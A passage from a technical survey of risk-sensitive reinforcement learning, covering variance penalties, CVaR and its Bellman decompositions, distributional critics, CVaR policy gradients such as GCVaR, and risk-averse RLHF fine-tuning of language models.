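The agent must also remember how the first step turned out, because the state at the second step is the same either way. Randomising can help as well. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may be at most 0.5. An agent that always chooses the same action can only choose the first, but an agent that randomises can choose the second about 29% of the time and stay within the limit.

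Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that finding a good policy under such a limit is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly (in polynomial time) unless P = NP. Their proof takes the puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums and turns it into a decision process. Half of the episodes end immediately with a reward of 0. The others pass through one state for each number, where the agent either gains or loses that amount. The variance can be zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so anyone who could quickly find a zero-variance policy could also quickly solve the puzzle.

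The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large. For whole-number rewards of moderate size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that adds the accumulated reward to the state and tracks the mean of the return and the mean of its square. Both are linear in the probabilities of the final states, so standard linear programming applies. For policies that use only the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even with small numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the field as lacking an efficient approach to the mean and variance of an episode's total reward.

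### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

For CVaR, adding one number to the state is enough to recover a Bellman equation. Bäuerle and Ott showed this in 2011, and Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) set out the construction in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. It starts from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which uses a trial threshold η. For a fixed η, the best policy minimises the average shortfall, $E[(\eta-Z)^+]$. Because this is an ordinary average, a Bellman equation holds as long as the state includes the gap between η and the rewards collected so far.

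In the example, the right threshold is 0. When the agent chooses, it has collected nothing, so the sure 0 has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.5. The agent takes the sure 0, as planned.

The gap also determines how cautious the agent is at each moment. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, say that an agent becomes more careful after good news. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, say that it can take more risk once it has collected plenty of reward. Both can be true, since an agent slightly above its threshold avoids anything that might take it below, while one far above can take risks freely because no outcome would put it in the tail.

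An agent that is certain to finish below the threshold maximises the mean. Suppose the delivery robot is scored on the CVaR of a whole day's total. Because "fast" has the higher mean, the robot would take it past the staircase on every remaining trip once the day has gone badly enough, which some owners would not want.

To find η, Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current η and resetting η to that policy's α-quantile. If the procedure starts at η = 10 in the example, it first picks the gamble, whose 75% quantile is −1. At η = −1 both options score −7, so the procedure may stop there and miss the −6.67. Searching over many values of η avoids this problem but takes more computation.

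Muni and colleagues list other drawbacks. The extra number is continuous, so even a small problem has infinitely many states unless the number is rounded to a grid. The agent also gets no reward until the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. In a task with no fixed end, the equation has a useless solution, because when every reward along the way is zero, a value of zero everywhere satisfies it.

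Muni and colleagues fix this by rewarding the agent at each step for the amount by which it reduces its shortfall. With η = 5, no discounting and rewards of 2, −1 and 6, the shortfall goes from 5 to 3, 4 and 0, so the new rewards are 2, −1 and 4. The new rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy is unchanged. They proved that repeated updates with these rewards converge from any bounded starting guess. One run covers every threshold on the grid, and so every α.

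### Nested risk

A nested criterion applies the risk measure again at every step. For CVaR, the definition is

$$D(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[R+\gamma D(S',\pi(S'))\bigr],$$

which is Bellman's equation with CVaR in place of the average. Plans are consistent over time by construction, and some best policy depends only on the current state. Static CVaR, by contrast, scores the return of the whole episode once.

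The nested score is hard to interpret. In the example, the gamble is worth 6 at the choice, so the nested score at the start is the 75% CVaR of −10 and 6, which is −4.67. The agent gambles, and by this score it never has reason to change that choice. But its worst 75% of episodes average −7.0, not −4.67, and another available policy does better on that average.

Lim and Malik prove that nested CVaR can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an episode returns 0 if two bad events happen in a row, each with probability 0.3, and otherwise returns 1. The return is 0 in 9% of episodes, so the 20% CVaR is 0.55. The nested score is 0, because the bad event has a 30% chance at each step and so makes up all of the worst 20% of outcomes. An agent using the nested criterion would choose a guaranteed return of 0.1 over this policy.

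*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the drawback as compounding, because the criterion accounts for poor outcomes at every step. Two steps at a 5% risk level can put all the weight on outcomes with a probability of one in 400. Someone who wants a 5% level over a whole episode would have to choose a different level for each step, and the right levels depend on the task.

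### Exponential utility and long-run CVaR

The exponential criterion keeps a recursion because the exponential of a sum is a product. With no discounting, the certainty equivalent $Q^\beta$ satisfies

$$Q^\beta(s,a)=E\text{-free reward}+\tfrac1\beta\log E\bigl[e^{\beta Q^\beta(S',A')}\bigr],$$

where the "E-free" reward is the immediate reward $r(s,a)$, which stands outside the expectation $E$ because the state and action fix it. In the example, an agent with β = −0.1 prefers the gamble both at the start and at the choice, and one with β = −1 prefers the sure 0 both times. A return of −10 in the other branch adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so it cannot change the answer.

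One drawback of the exponential criterion is numerical. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained networks to predict the exponential of β times the return on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. With β = −1 and a return of 500, that exponential is about 10⁻²¹⁷, far too small for the usual number formats. The predictions and the training signal were almost zero for negative β and enormous for positive β, and only one of four settings of β led to an optimal policy. All four did when the researchers had the network learn the logarithm instead and rescaled and clipped its updates. Even with these changes, the criterion can represent only one family of risk preferences.

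A different criterion suits systems that run without episodes. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, consider the CVaR of a single step's cost once the system has settled into a steady state. In terms of rewards, each step contributes

$$v-\tfrac1\alpha E\bigl[(v-R)^+\bigr]$$

for a threshold $v$, and the criterion averages these contributions over time. With $v$ fixed, a Bellman equation for long-run averages applies. But the right $v$ is the VaR of the current policy, so it moves as the agent learns. Wang and colleagues update the threshold, the action values and the policy together from one continuous run, and change the policy more slowly than the threshold. They proved that the policy converges to a locally best one if it comes close enough late enough in training.

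This criterion cannot distinguish scattered bad steps from a cluster of them. It suits an operator who wants fewer costly days, but it would not help one who would go bankrupt after ten in a row.

### CVaR as planning against an adversary

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that static CVaR equals the average return when an adversary alters the transition probabilities to hurt the agent. The adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor. The probabilities at each step must still sum to 1, and the product of the factors along any path may not exceed 1/α.

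With α = 0.75, the limit is 4/3. In the example, the adversary raises the chance of −10 from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3. This lowers the chance of reaching the choice from 1/2 to 1/3, a factor of 2/3. If the agent gambles, the adversary can then double the chance of −1, making it certain, because the combined factor is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is within the limit. The average is 2/3 × (−10) + 1/3 × (−1) = −7.0, which is the CVaR.

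Nested CVaR corresponds to an adversary with a fresh limit of 1/α at each step, so it can do far more damage over many steps. At any single step it can do less, because it cannot carry over unused budget. At the choice, it can raise the chance of −1 only to 2/3, so the nested score came out too high.

This result gives a second reason to use CVaR, because a policy with a good CVaR also performs well when the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. It doesn't protect against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. If the model leaves out the staircase, for example, no choice of α will make the robot's policy account for it.

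Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that adds the current risk level to the state in place of the accumulated reward. It updates the level after each transition, as when 75% became 50% in the example. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to put on a grid, and one run was supposed to give the best policy for every α. Other researchers built on the method for years, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

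The method is not correct in general. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision and α = 0.5. Half of the episodes return 10. In the other half, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Choosing the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and choosing the gamble gives −14, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The method computes 4, which no policy achieves, and using a finer grid does not fix the error.

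The algorithm goes wrong by letting the agent choose an action after seeing how the adversary has allocated its budget. A real policy commits to an action first, and the adversary then picks the worst allocation for that action. In the algorithm, if the adversary puts all its weight on the half with the choice, the agent switches to the gamble, whose mean is 40. To prevent this, the adversary puts less weight there and accepts a value of 4. The two actions tie at that allocation, so an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way ends up with −14.

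Hau and colleagues confirmed that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and that adding the accumulated reward remains sound. A similar decomposition works for optimising VaR because both steps are maximisations, so their order does not matter.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) found that when a policy's actions depend on the running risk level, the computed value can be higher than the policy's true CVaR but never lower. They also found a decision process in which no single policy of this kind is best for all starting risk levels, so no algorithm can find one. They advise training a policy for the risk level the owner wants.

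### Learning the whole distribution

A critic is the part of a learning program that estimates returns. An ordinary critic learns the average return for each state and action, while a distributional critic uses the distributional Bellman equation to learn the return distribution. Analysts can use a similar recursion to estimate a CDF from logged data.

Repeated updates converge for a fixed policy, but Bellemare and colleagues found that they can be unstable while the agent is improving its policy. Two policies can have the same mean return but quite different return distributions, and the critic may switch between them.

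Their original agent also left a gap between theory and practice. The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance to measure error, which is roughly the amount of probability moved to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) pointed out that ordinary gradient training cannot in general minimise this distance, and proposed learning quantiles instead.

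Such a critic stores $N$ numbers for each state and action as estimates of the quantiles at levels $(i-\tfrac12)/N$, for $i$ from 1 to $N$. Each training sample combines an observed reward with the critic's estimates for the next state. A sample above an estimate raises it with weight τ, the level of that quantile, and a sample below lowers it with weight 1 − τ. For the 5% quantile, a sample below counts 19 times as much as one above. The estimate settles where a fraction τ of the samples lie below it.

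If $N$ is too small, the critic can miss rare disasters. With 20 quantiles, the lowest quantile level is 2.5%. The "fast" policy falls on 2% of trips, so even a perfectly trained critic would estimate both its lowest quantile and its 5% CVaR as 6. With 100 quantiles, the lowest five would be −50, −50, 6, 6 and 6, which average to the correct CVaR of −16.4.

Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step, as many algorithms have done once they have the distribution, can lead to a poor CVaR for the whole episode. In the example, an agent that does this compares 6 with 0, takes the gamble and ends up with an episode CVaR of −7.0. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate critic, because the agent uses a CVaR level of 75% at a point where the episode's criterion requires 50%.

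This rule also does not optimise nested CVaR. In the example with two bad events, an agent choosing at the start would keep the policy because its true CVaR of 0.55 is higher than the sure 0.1, whereas the nested criterion prefers the sure 0.1. Lim and Malik prove that the rule can fail to optimise either criterion. They propose that the agent carry a threshold through the episode and choose the action with the smallest average shortfall below it. They show that this can recover the best policy when that policy depends only on the current state, but they do not show that training always finds it.

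Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extended the approach to static spectral risk, which weights quantiles more flexibly than CVaR. Their agent's state also includes the accumulated reward and the current discount. The method alternates between turning the latest return distribution into a utility function and finding the best policy for that function. The score never gets worse from round to round, but the method may not reach the best policy. Searching over all thresholds is possible for CVaR but impractical for a general spectral measure, which needs a threshold for every quantile.

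They also calculate how the agent's preferences shift during an episode. In one example, the criterion is 0.7 times the 40% CVaR plus 0.3 times the 80% CVaR. After the first step, the 40% and 80% levels become 50% and 87% in the worse state, and 25% and 70% in the better one.

In a simulated trading task, an agent that used 50% CVaR at every step had an episode CVaR of 0.14, compared with 0.27 for the static method. At the 20% level, the per-step agent had a slightly higher episode CVaR (−0.17 against −0.21) but a lower mean return (0.40 against 0.56). The per-step rule can therefore do well on episode CVaR in some tasks, but is not guaranteed to.

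On a moon-landing task with wind, the best results came from weighting the mean and the 20% CVaR equally. That agent's mean return was 31.7 and its 20% CVaR was −2.9, while an agent trained only on the mean scored 32.7 and −24.8. The CVaR figures varied by about 20 points between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The equally weighted agent also had a better CVaR than the agent trained on 20% CVaR alone, which scored −13.5, perhaps because that agent ignores most of what happens in its better episodes. The same difficulty affects methods that skip the recursion and adjust a policy directly from its worst sampled episodes.

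## Training a policy on its worst outcomes

Policy gradient methods avoid splitting risk over time, because they score only complete episodes. The program runs its current policy many times, then adjusts the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, so that good episodes become more likely. For the average return, the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) is

$$\nabla E[Z]=E[Z\,U],\qquad U=\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t).$$

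Here $U$ is the direction to move θ to make that episode's actions more likely. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out and the program can compute $U$ without them. Because $U$ averages to zero over all episodes, subtracting a constant from every return leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Programmers call such a constant a baseline and use it to reduce noise.

### The gradient of a variance penalty

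Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, extended the method to variance. Write $J$ for the mean return. The variance is $E[Z^2]-J^2$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}(Z)=E[Z^2U]-2J\,\nabla J .$$

The first term is an ordinary average over episodes, but the second is a product of two averages, which one episode cannot estimate. If a program used the same episode for both factors, it would estimate $J$ by $Z$ and $\nabla J$ by $ZU$, and their product averages $E[Z^2U]$ instead of $J\,\nabla J$. The whole estimate would then average $-E[Z^2U]$, so a program meant to reduce the variance would increase the average squared return.

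Two independent episodes solve the problem, because $Z_1 \cdot Z_2U_2$ does average $J\,\nabla J$. The alternative, which Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor chose, is to keep a running estimate $\tilde J$ of the mean return. The policy must change more slowly than $\tilde J$, so that the estimate keeps up with it. For a fixed penalty λ, each episode then moves θ in proportion to

$$\bigl[Z-\lambda\,(Z^2-2\tilde J Z)\bigr]\,U .$$

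(The update printed in the paper leaves out the last $Z$.)

They proved that the method converges, but only to a local optimum, which can be a bad one. In a small example from the same paper, an agent makes two choices, each worth +1 or −1. Fixing both choices in advance gives a total of 2, 0 or −2 with no variance, while choosing at random adds variance. With λ = 1, a policy that picks +1 less than a quarter of the time at each step improves its score by picking it even less often, so gradient ascent from there ends at −2, the lowest possible total.

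In a simulated investment problem, limiting variance produced a safer policy with lower gains than maximising the mean did. Maximising the Sharpe ratio produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset, which made Tamar and colleagues doubt that the ratio was a prudent choice.

### Deriving the CVaR gradient

CVaR needs a different derivation, because a change in the policy also moves the threshold that defines the tail. Tamar and colleagues worked this out in their 2015 paper on CVaR. Let $f(z)$ be the probability density of the return, ν its VaR, and ∂ the derivative with respect to one parameter of the policy. By definition, a fixed probability α lies below ν:

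$$\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} f(z)\,dz=\alpha .$$

Since α does not change, the derivative of the left side is zero. One part of it comes from the change in $f$ and the other from the movement of the threshold:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}\partial f(z)\,dz+f(\nu)\,\partial\nu=0 .$$

CVaR is $\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z f(z)\,dz$, and its derivative has the same two parts:

$$\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Bigl[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,\partial f(z)\,dz+\nu f(\nu)\,\partial\nu\Bigr].$$

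The term $\partial\nu$ would be hard to estimate from samples. The previous equation allows $f(\nu)\,\partial\nu$ to be replaced by $-\int\partial f$, which leaves

$$\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}(z-\nu)\,\partial f(z)\,dz .$$

Finally, $\partial f = f\,\partial\log f$ turns the integral back into an average. For whole episodes, $U$ takes the place of $\partial\log f$:

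$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha E\bigl[(Z-\nu)\,U\,\mathbf 1\{Z\le\nu\}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{Z\le\nu\}$ is 1 for episodes at or below the VaR and 0 for the rest. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives the same gradient if its threshold η stays fixed at the VaR.

To check the formula, suppose the delivery robot picks "fast" with probability $p$ and "slow" otherwise. For $p$ above one half, the 5% VaR is 6 and the 5% CVaR is $6-22.4p$, so the gradient with respect to $p$ should be −22.4. Delayed trips return exactly the VaR, so they contribute nothing to the formula. Falls happen on 2% of "fast" trips and return 56 less than the VaR. For a "fast" trip $U$ is $1/p$, which cancels the probability of choosing "fast", so the formula also gives 20 × 0.02 × (−56) = −22.4.

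### Why the VaR has to be subtracted

Running the ordinary policy gradient on only the worst episodes leaves out ν. For the robot, this gives 20 × (0.02 × (−50) + 0.08 × 6) = −10.4, which has the right sign but the wrong size, since the true gradient is −22.4. Suppose the owner then adds 20 points to every return. This does not change which policy is safer, and the true gradient stays at −22.4. But the version without ν becomes +29.6, so training would make the robot take the staircase more often.

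The baseline is optional in the ordinary gradient because $U$ averages to zero over all episodes, but $U$ does not average to zero over the tail. Here every tail episode is a "fast" trip with a positive $U$. If the returns are also positive, then without the baseline the program reinforces the choice that put those trips in the tail.

Tamar and colleagues give an example with a normally distributed return of mean θ and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.5 the true gradient is always 1, but the version without ν gives about 1 − 0.8θ. That value has the wrong sign for any θ above about 1.25, and its error grows without limit as θ increases. (The paper's appendix has the sign of the θ term reversed.) More data does not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

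### The GCVaR algorithm and Tetris

Their estimator, GCVaR, follows the formula closely:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and sort the returns.
2. Take the return in position αN from the bottom, rounding up, as the estimate $\tilde v$ of the VaR.
3. For each episode at or below $\tilde v$, multiply $Z-\tilde v$ by $U$. Add up the results and divide by αN.

The program then moves θ a small step in that direction and starts again with a new batch. Since $\tilde v$ is an estimate, the gradient has a bias of order $N^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the batch roughly halves the bound on the bias. The proof of convergence to a local optimum requires batches that grow during training, though very slowly. With steps of size $1/i$, a batch of $(\log i)^4$ episodes at iteration $i$ is enough.

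In 2015, Tamar and colleagues tested GCVaR on Tetris. They scored 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one, two, three and four lines at once, and stopped each game after 1,000 steps. A player could therefore clear single lines steadily or build up the board and wait for a more valuable clearance. They first trained a policy on the average score for a few iterations, then continued training it with either the ordinary gradient or GCVaR, at α = 0.05 and with 1,000 games per update.

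The GCVaR policy ended with a lower average score but a better 5% CVaR. The two policies differed most in their weight on "wells", deep gaps in a column between filled neighbours. Filling a well can clear several lines, but leaving it open raises the stack. The researchers concluded from the weights that the GCVaR policy avoids wells, but they did not count wells in actual games. The experiment was meant to show only that the gradient works on a problem with far too many states to list, and other methods already played Tetris better on average. The policy used only the current board, although the best policy for CVaR may also need the score so far.

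### Few useful episodes, and none of them successes

GCVaR learns only from the tail, so 950 of the 1,000 Tetris games in each update served only to locate the threshold, the VaR. The robot example learns from an even smaller share of its data. The robot falls in about 8 of 400 "fast" trips, and only those falls contribute to the update because the outcomes of the delayed trips exactly equal the VaR.

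The weight $Z-\nu$ is also never positive, so GCVaR can make bad episodes less likely but cannot directly make good ones more likely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) named this problem "blindness to success" and demonstrated it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A short path passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32, and a longer path avoids the zone. The short path has the better mean, but the longer path has the better 5% CVaR.

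GCVaR failed to learn the long path. During training the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent had wandered without meeting the guard or the target in all of the worst episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so $Z-\tilde v$ was zero for each and the policy did not change.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that this trap is hard to leave. Suppose a fraction β of episodes share the same lowest return, with β greater than α. The probability that training gets out within $n$ updates is then at most

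$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the bound is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make it smaller, so collecting more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Starting from a policy trained on the mean, as in the Tetris test, doesn't solve the maze either, because that policy already prefers the short path.

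### Sampling more of the dangerous cases

Importance sampling deals with the waste of data. The program trains in a simulator where bad luck is more common and gives each episode a weight that corrects for this. If the simulated staircase causes a fall on 20% of "fast" trips instead of 2%, then 400 trips contain about 80 falls, and each fall counts one tenth as much. (These weights correct for a changed environment. In off-policy evaluation they correct for a changed policy.)

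Tamar and colleagues tested importance sampling in Tetris at α = 0.01 with only 200 games per update, where ordinary sampling would leave about two games in the tail. Training converged more than twice as fast as without importance sampling. Greenberg and colleagues showed that, in theory, sampling exactly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value, at least a twentyfold reduction at α = 0.05. A real sampler only approximates the tail, so it reduces the variance less.

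Training on more dangerous conditions does not by itself cure blindness to success, so Greenberg and colleagues combined two mechanisms. The first is a sampler that, after each batch, shifts later sampling towards the conditions behind the worst returns, such as how often the guard was present and how much it charged. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions in case the dangers change as the agent learns. The second mechanism starts training at α = 1, the plain average, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training, so that early updates include successful episodes.

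In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it used both the sampler and the gradual α. It stayed stuck like GCVaR with the sampler alone, and learned the short path with the gradual α alone.

In their driving test, which was closer to a practical problem, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds, and the car brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, the combined method had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the policy trained on the mean had. GCVaR's CVaR was worse than even that policy's. In a third test, on renting servers, GCVaR kept eight running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

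This approach requires control over the training conditions. A simulator provides that control, and choosing the hours at which a test car drives provides some of it. Someone also has to choose which conditions the sampler may vary. The sampler cannot produce conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as a staircase.

### Learning from the remaining episodes

Other remedies learn more from each batch without changing the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed mixture policies, which combine a fixed or separately trained risk-neutral policy with an adjustable part. The agent can then do the task from the start and only has to learn where to be cautious. According to Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, this works mainly when the cautious and risk-neutral actions are the same in most states.

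*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each return $Z$ with $\min(Z,C)$ and maximises the average. The right cap $C$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR. For a robot choosing between "fast" and "slow" at α = 0.05, $C$ is 7, so "slow" scores 7 and "fast" scores 0.02 × (−50) + 0.08 × 6 + 0.90 × 7 = 5.78.

On average, the capped return has the same gradient as the shortfall below $C$. The advantage comes from where the threshold is set. GCVaR uses the current policy's VaR, and by definition few episodes fall below it. A badly trained policy's returns fall below the best policy's VaR most of the time, so early in training nearly every episode carries information. An agent that reaches the target gets more credit than one that wanders. As the policy improves, fewer episodes fall below the cap and the signal becomes sparse again. The method also spreads the capped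 return over the steps of the episode, which produces the same per-step rewards that Muni and colleagues use for shortfall.

Nobody knows the right cap before training. With a cap of 9, "fast" would score 7.58 and beat "slow", which would score 7.5. With a cap of −50, all policies would score the same. *Return Capping* found significant improvements over plain CVaR gradients in several environments, but in some of them the results were sensitive to the minimum allowed cap.

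Luo and Delage split the objective into two parts, CVaR and the average of the quantiles up to α. The parts are equal by definition, so the split doesn't change which policy is best. But a quantile, unlike CVaR, has a Bellman-style recursion for choosing actions, which lets the program learn from every step of every episode.

For each episode, the program draws a quantile level between 0 and α, and a critic predicts the return at that level. An action becomes more likely if the reward and next state are better than predicted, and less likely if they are worse. After each step, the program adjusts the level based on the rewards so far. Luo and Delage have no proof that this part converges from an arbitrary starting point. A programmer can phase it out during training, which leaves the plain CVaR gradient and its guarantee.

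They compared the methods on three tasks, each with a region of noisy rewards that a cautious agent should avoid. They also included a 2024 method by Kim and Min that predicts how likely an episode is to end in the tail and multiplies its rewards by that probability. Each update used only 20 episodes, so the tail contained two episodes in the maze (α = 0.1) and four in the other tasks (α = 0.2).

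| Method | Maze | Moon landing | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | no reasonable policy | learned slowly | learned slowly, mostly avoided the noise |
| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than plain | faster than plain, slower than the rest |
| Tail prediction | learned at first, then failed | no reasonable policy | high return, often in the noisy region |
| Return capping | high return, cautious path in some runs only | high return, less cautious than quantile gradients | high return, often in the noisy region |
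| Quantile gradients | cautious path, learned quickly | high return, nearly always landed on the quiet side | high return, avoided the noise |

Quantile gradients did best throughout, but the method's inventors ran the comparison and chose tasks in which cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. In the maze, return capping had the correct cap, which would rarely be available in practice. The inventors left out the method of Greenberg and colleagues because it needs control of the environment, so the results don't show whether that method or quantile gradients would do better when a simulator is available.

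### Fine-tuning language models

The same gradients apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a language model to people's preferences. A prompt $x$ starts the episode. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the episode ends with the complete response $y$. A reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses, then gives the response a score $r(x,y)$. The return also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

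$$Z=r(x,y)-c\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $c$ sets the size of the penalty.

Since both the prompt and the response vary, "the worst 5%" can mean the worst 5% of all prompt-response pairs or the worst 5% of responses to each prompt. Suppose a model always gives a harmful response, scored 0, to one prompt in twenty and always gives a harmless one, scored 1, to the others. The 5% CVaR over all pairs is 0. Computing the CVaR for each prompt and averaging the results gives 0.95, which almost hides the failure.

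Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, also describe taking the tail over groups of annotators, so that a response scores badly if a minority finds it harmful, even when most people like it. They study in most detail a tail over the rival responses in a pairwise comparison. Their risk-sensitive models won more often on safety, with no statistically significant drop in how often people's modelled preferences favoured them.

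Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR into RLHF with *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method ranks the sampled responses by reward and updates the model on the low-scoring ones. They tested it on two older models, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, in three text-generation tasks. The tuned models responded more cautiously to negative or toxic prompts. They also did better over all prompts than models tuned with ordinary RLHF.

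That method needs a separate model for every α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose the level of caution when using it. A small additional network, trained together with the language model, predicts the threshold η of the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for each prompt and α. The objective takes the tail over the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. The adjustable model had about 1% more parameters than one with a fixed α and took 8% longer to train.

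The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. The tasks were to avoid harmful answers, continue film reviews positively and continue text without toxicity. The table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher is better throughout.

| Model | Harm, 20% | Harm, 80% | Reviews, 20% | Reviews, 80% | Toxicity, 20% | Toxicity, 80% |
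|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

Training at α = 0.9 is close to ordinary RLHF. On film reviews, it raised the average score for the worst 80% of outcomes from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered the score for the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. By comparison, training at α = 0.1 improved the worst 20% but somewhat lowered the average for the worst 80%. These review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best. On harm and toxicity, the improvements in the worst 20% were much larger than the variation between runs, and the average for the worst 80% did not fall. That average did not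 fall partly because the worst 20% make up a quarter of the worst 80%, so improving them also raises it.

The adjustable model performed nearly as well as models trained for a single α, including at levels it had not seen in training. Writing the desired risk level into the untrained model's prompt was far less effective, scoring 0.98 on the worst fifth of the harm task.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for choosing α, and that a user could raise α to make the model less careful. They recommend that operators of medical, legal and emergency services restrict users to a range of values they have checked.

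Estimating the tail of the outcomes for one prompt also requires sampling many responses to that prompt. Horwitz and colleagues point out that memory and cost limit each gradient estimate to tens or a few hundred samples. With so few samples, the bias of a risk estimate can matter more than its random error.

### Whether low scores mean real harm

All of these results measure the tail of a score. How closely that tail matches the most harmful responses depends on the reward model, and selecting the lowest scores also selects responses that the reward model scored low by mistake. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the reward model gives a low score to 90% of these and to 4% of the harmless ones. About 5% of all responses then score low, but fewer than one in five of those is harmful. Training on the worst 5% would mostly teach the policy to avoid harmless responses. It would do nothing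 directly to discourage harmful responses with good scores, because they would not be in the tail.

CVaR also magnifies such errors. An error in the tail can count up to 1/α times as much as in an average, or 20 times at α = 0.05. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied an agent that learns its reward from comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. Reversed labels can also change which episodes belong to the tail. Their bound on the agent's total loss has a part due to ordinary sampling, which grows with $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and a part due to reversed labels, which grows with $1/\alpha$. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore doubles the first and quadruples the second. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is still uncertain, and it lost less than an unweighted version under four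 simulated attacks. The theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features, which is much simpler than a language model's reward.

Another difficulty is that the toxicity score in Liu and colleagues' experiments is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, not of how severe the toxicity is. An obvious insult and an incitement to violence can both score close to −1, so the CVaR of these scores doesn't measure how much damage the worst responses would do. Training also counts the penalty for drifting from the original model, so a harmless response can land in the tail simply because the original model would rarely have written it.

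Some harm builds up over many responses. Horwitz and colleagues open with reports of chatbots that drew people into delusions over several weeks. Each message in such a conversation might score well, and a criterion that looks only at the lowest-scoring single responses would then miss the harm.

Liu and colleagues checked their results by having a different model, Gemma 4, rate the responses for safety from 0 to 10. Its ratings broadly matched the original ranking of the methods. This makes it less likely that the gains come only from exploiting one reward model, though two models can share the same errors. For a stronger test, they suggest having people rate a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst ratings. That would be expensive, because at α = 0.05 a hundred responses per prompt provide only five for the average, so a test with 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 human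 ratings.

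## Adding uncertainty about the agent's own estimates

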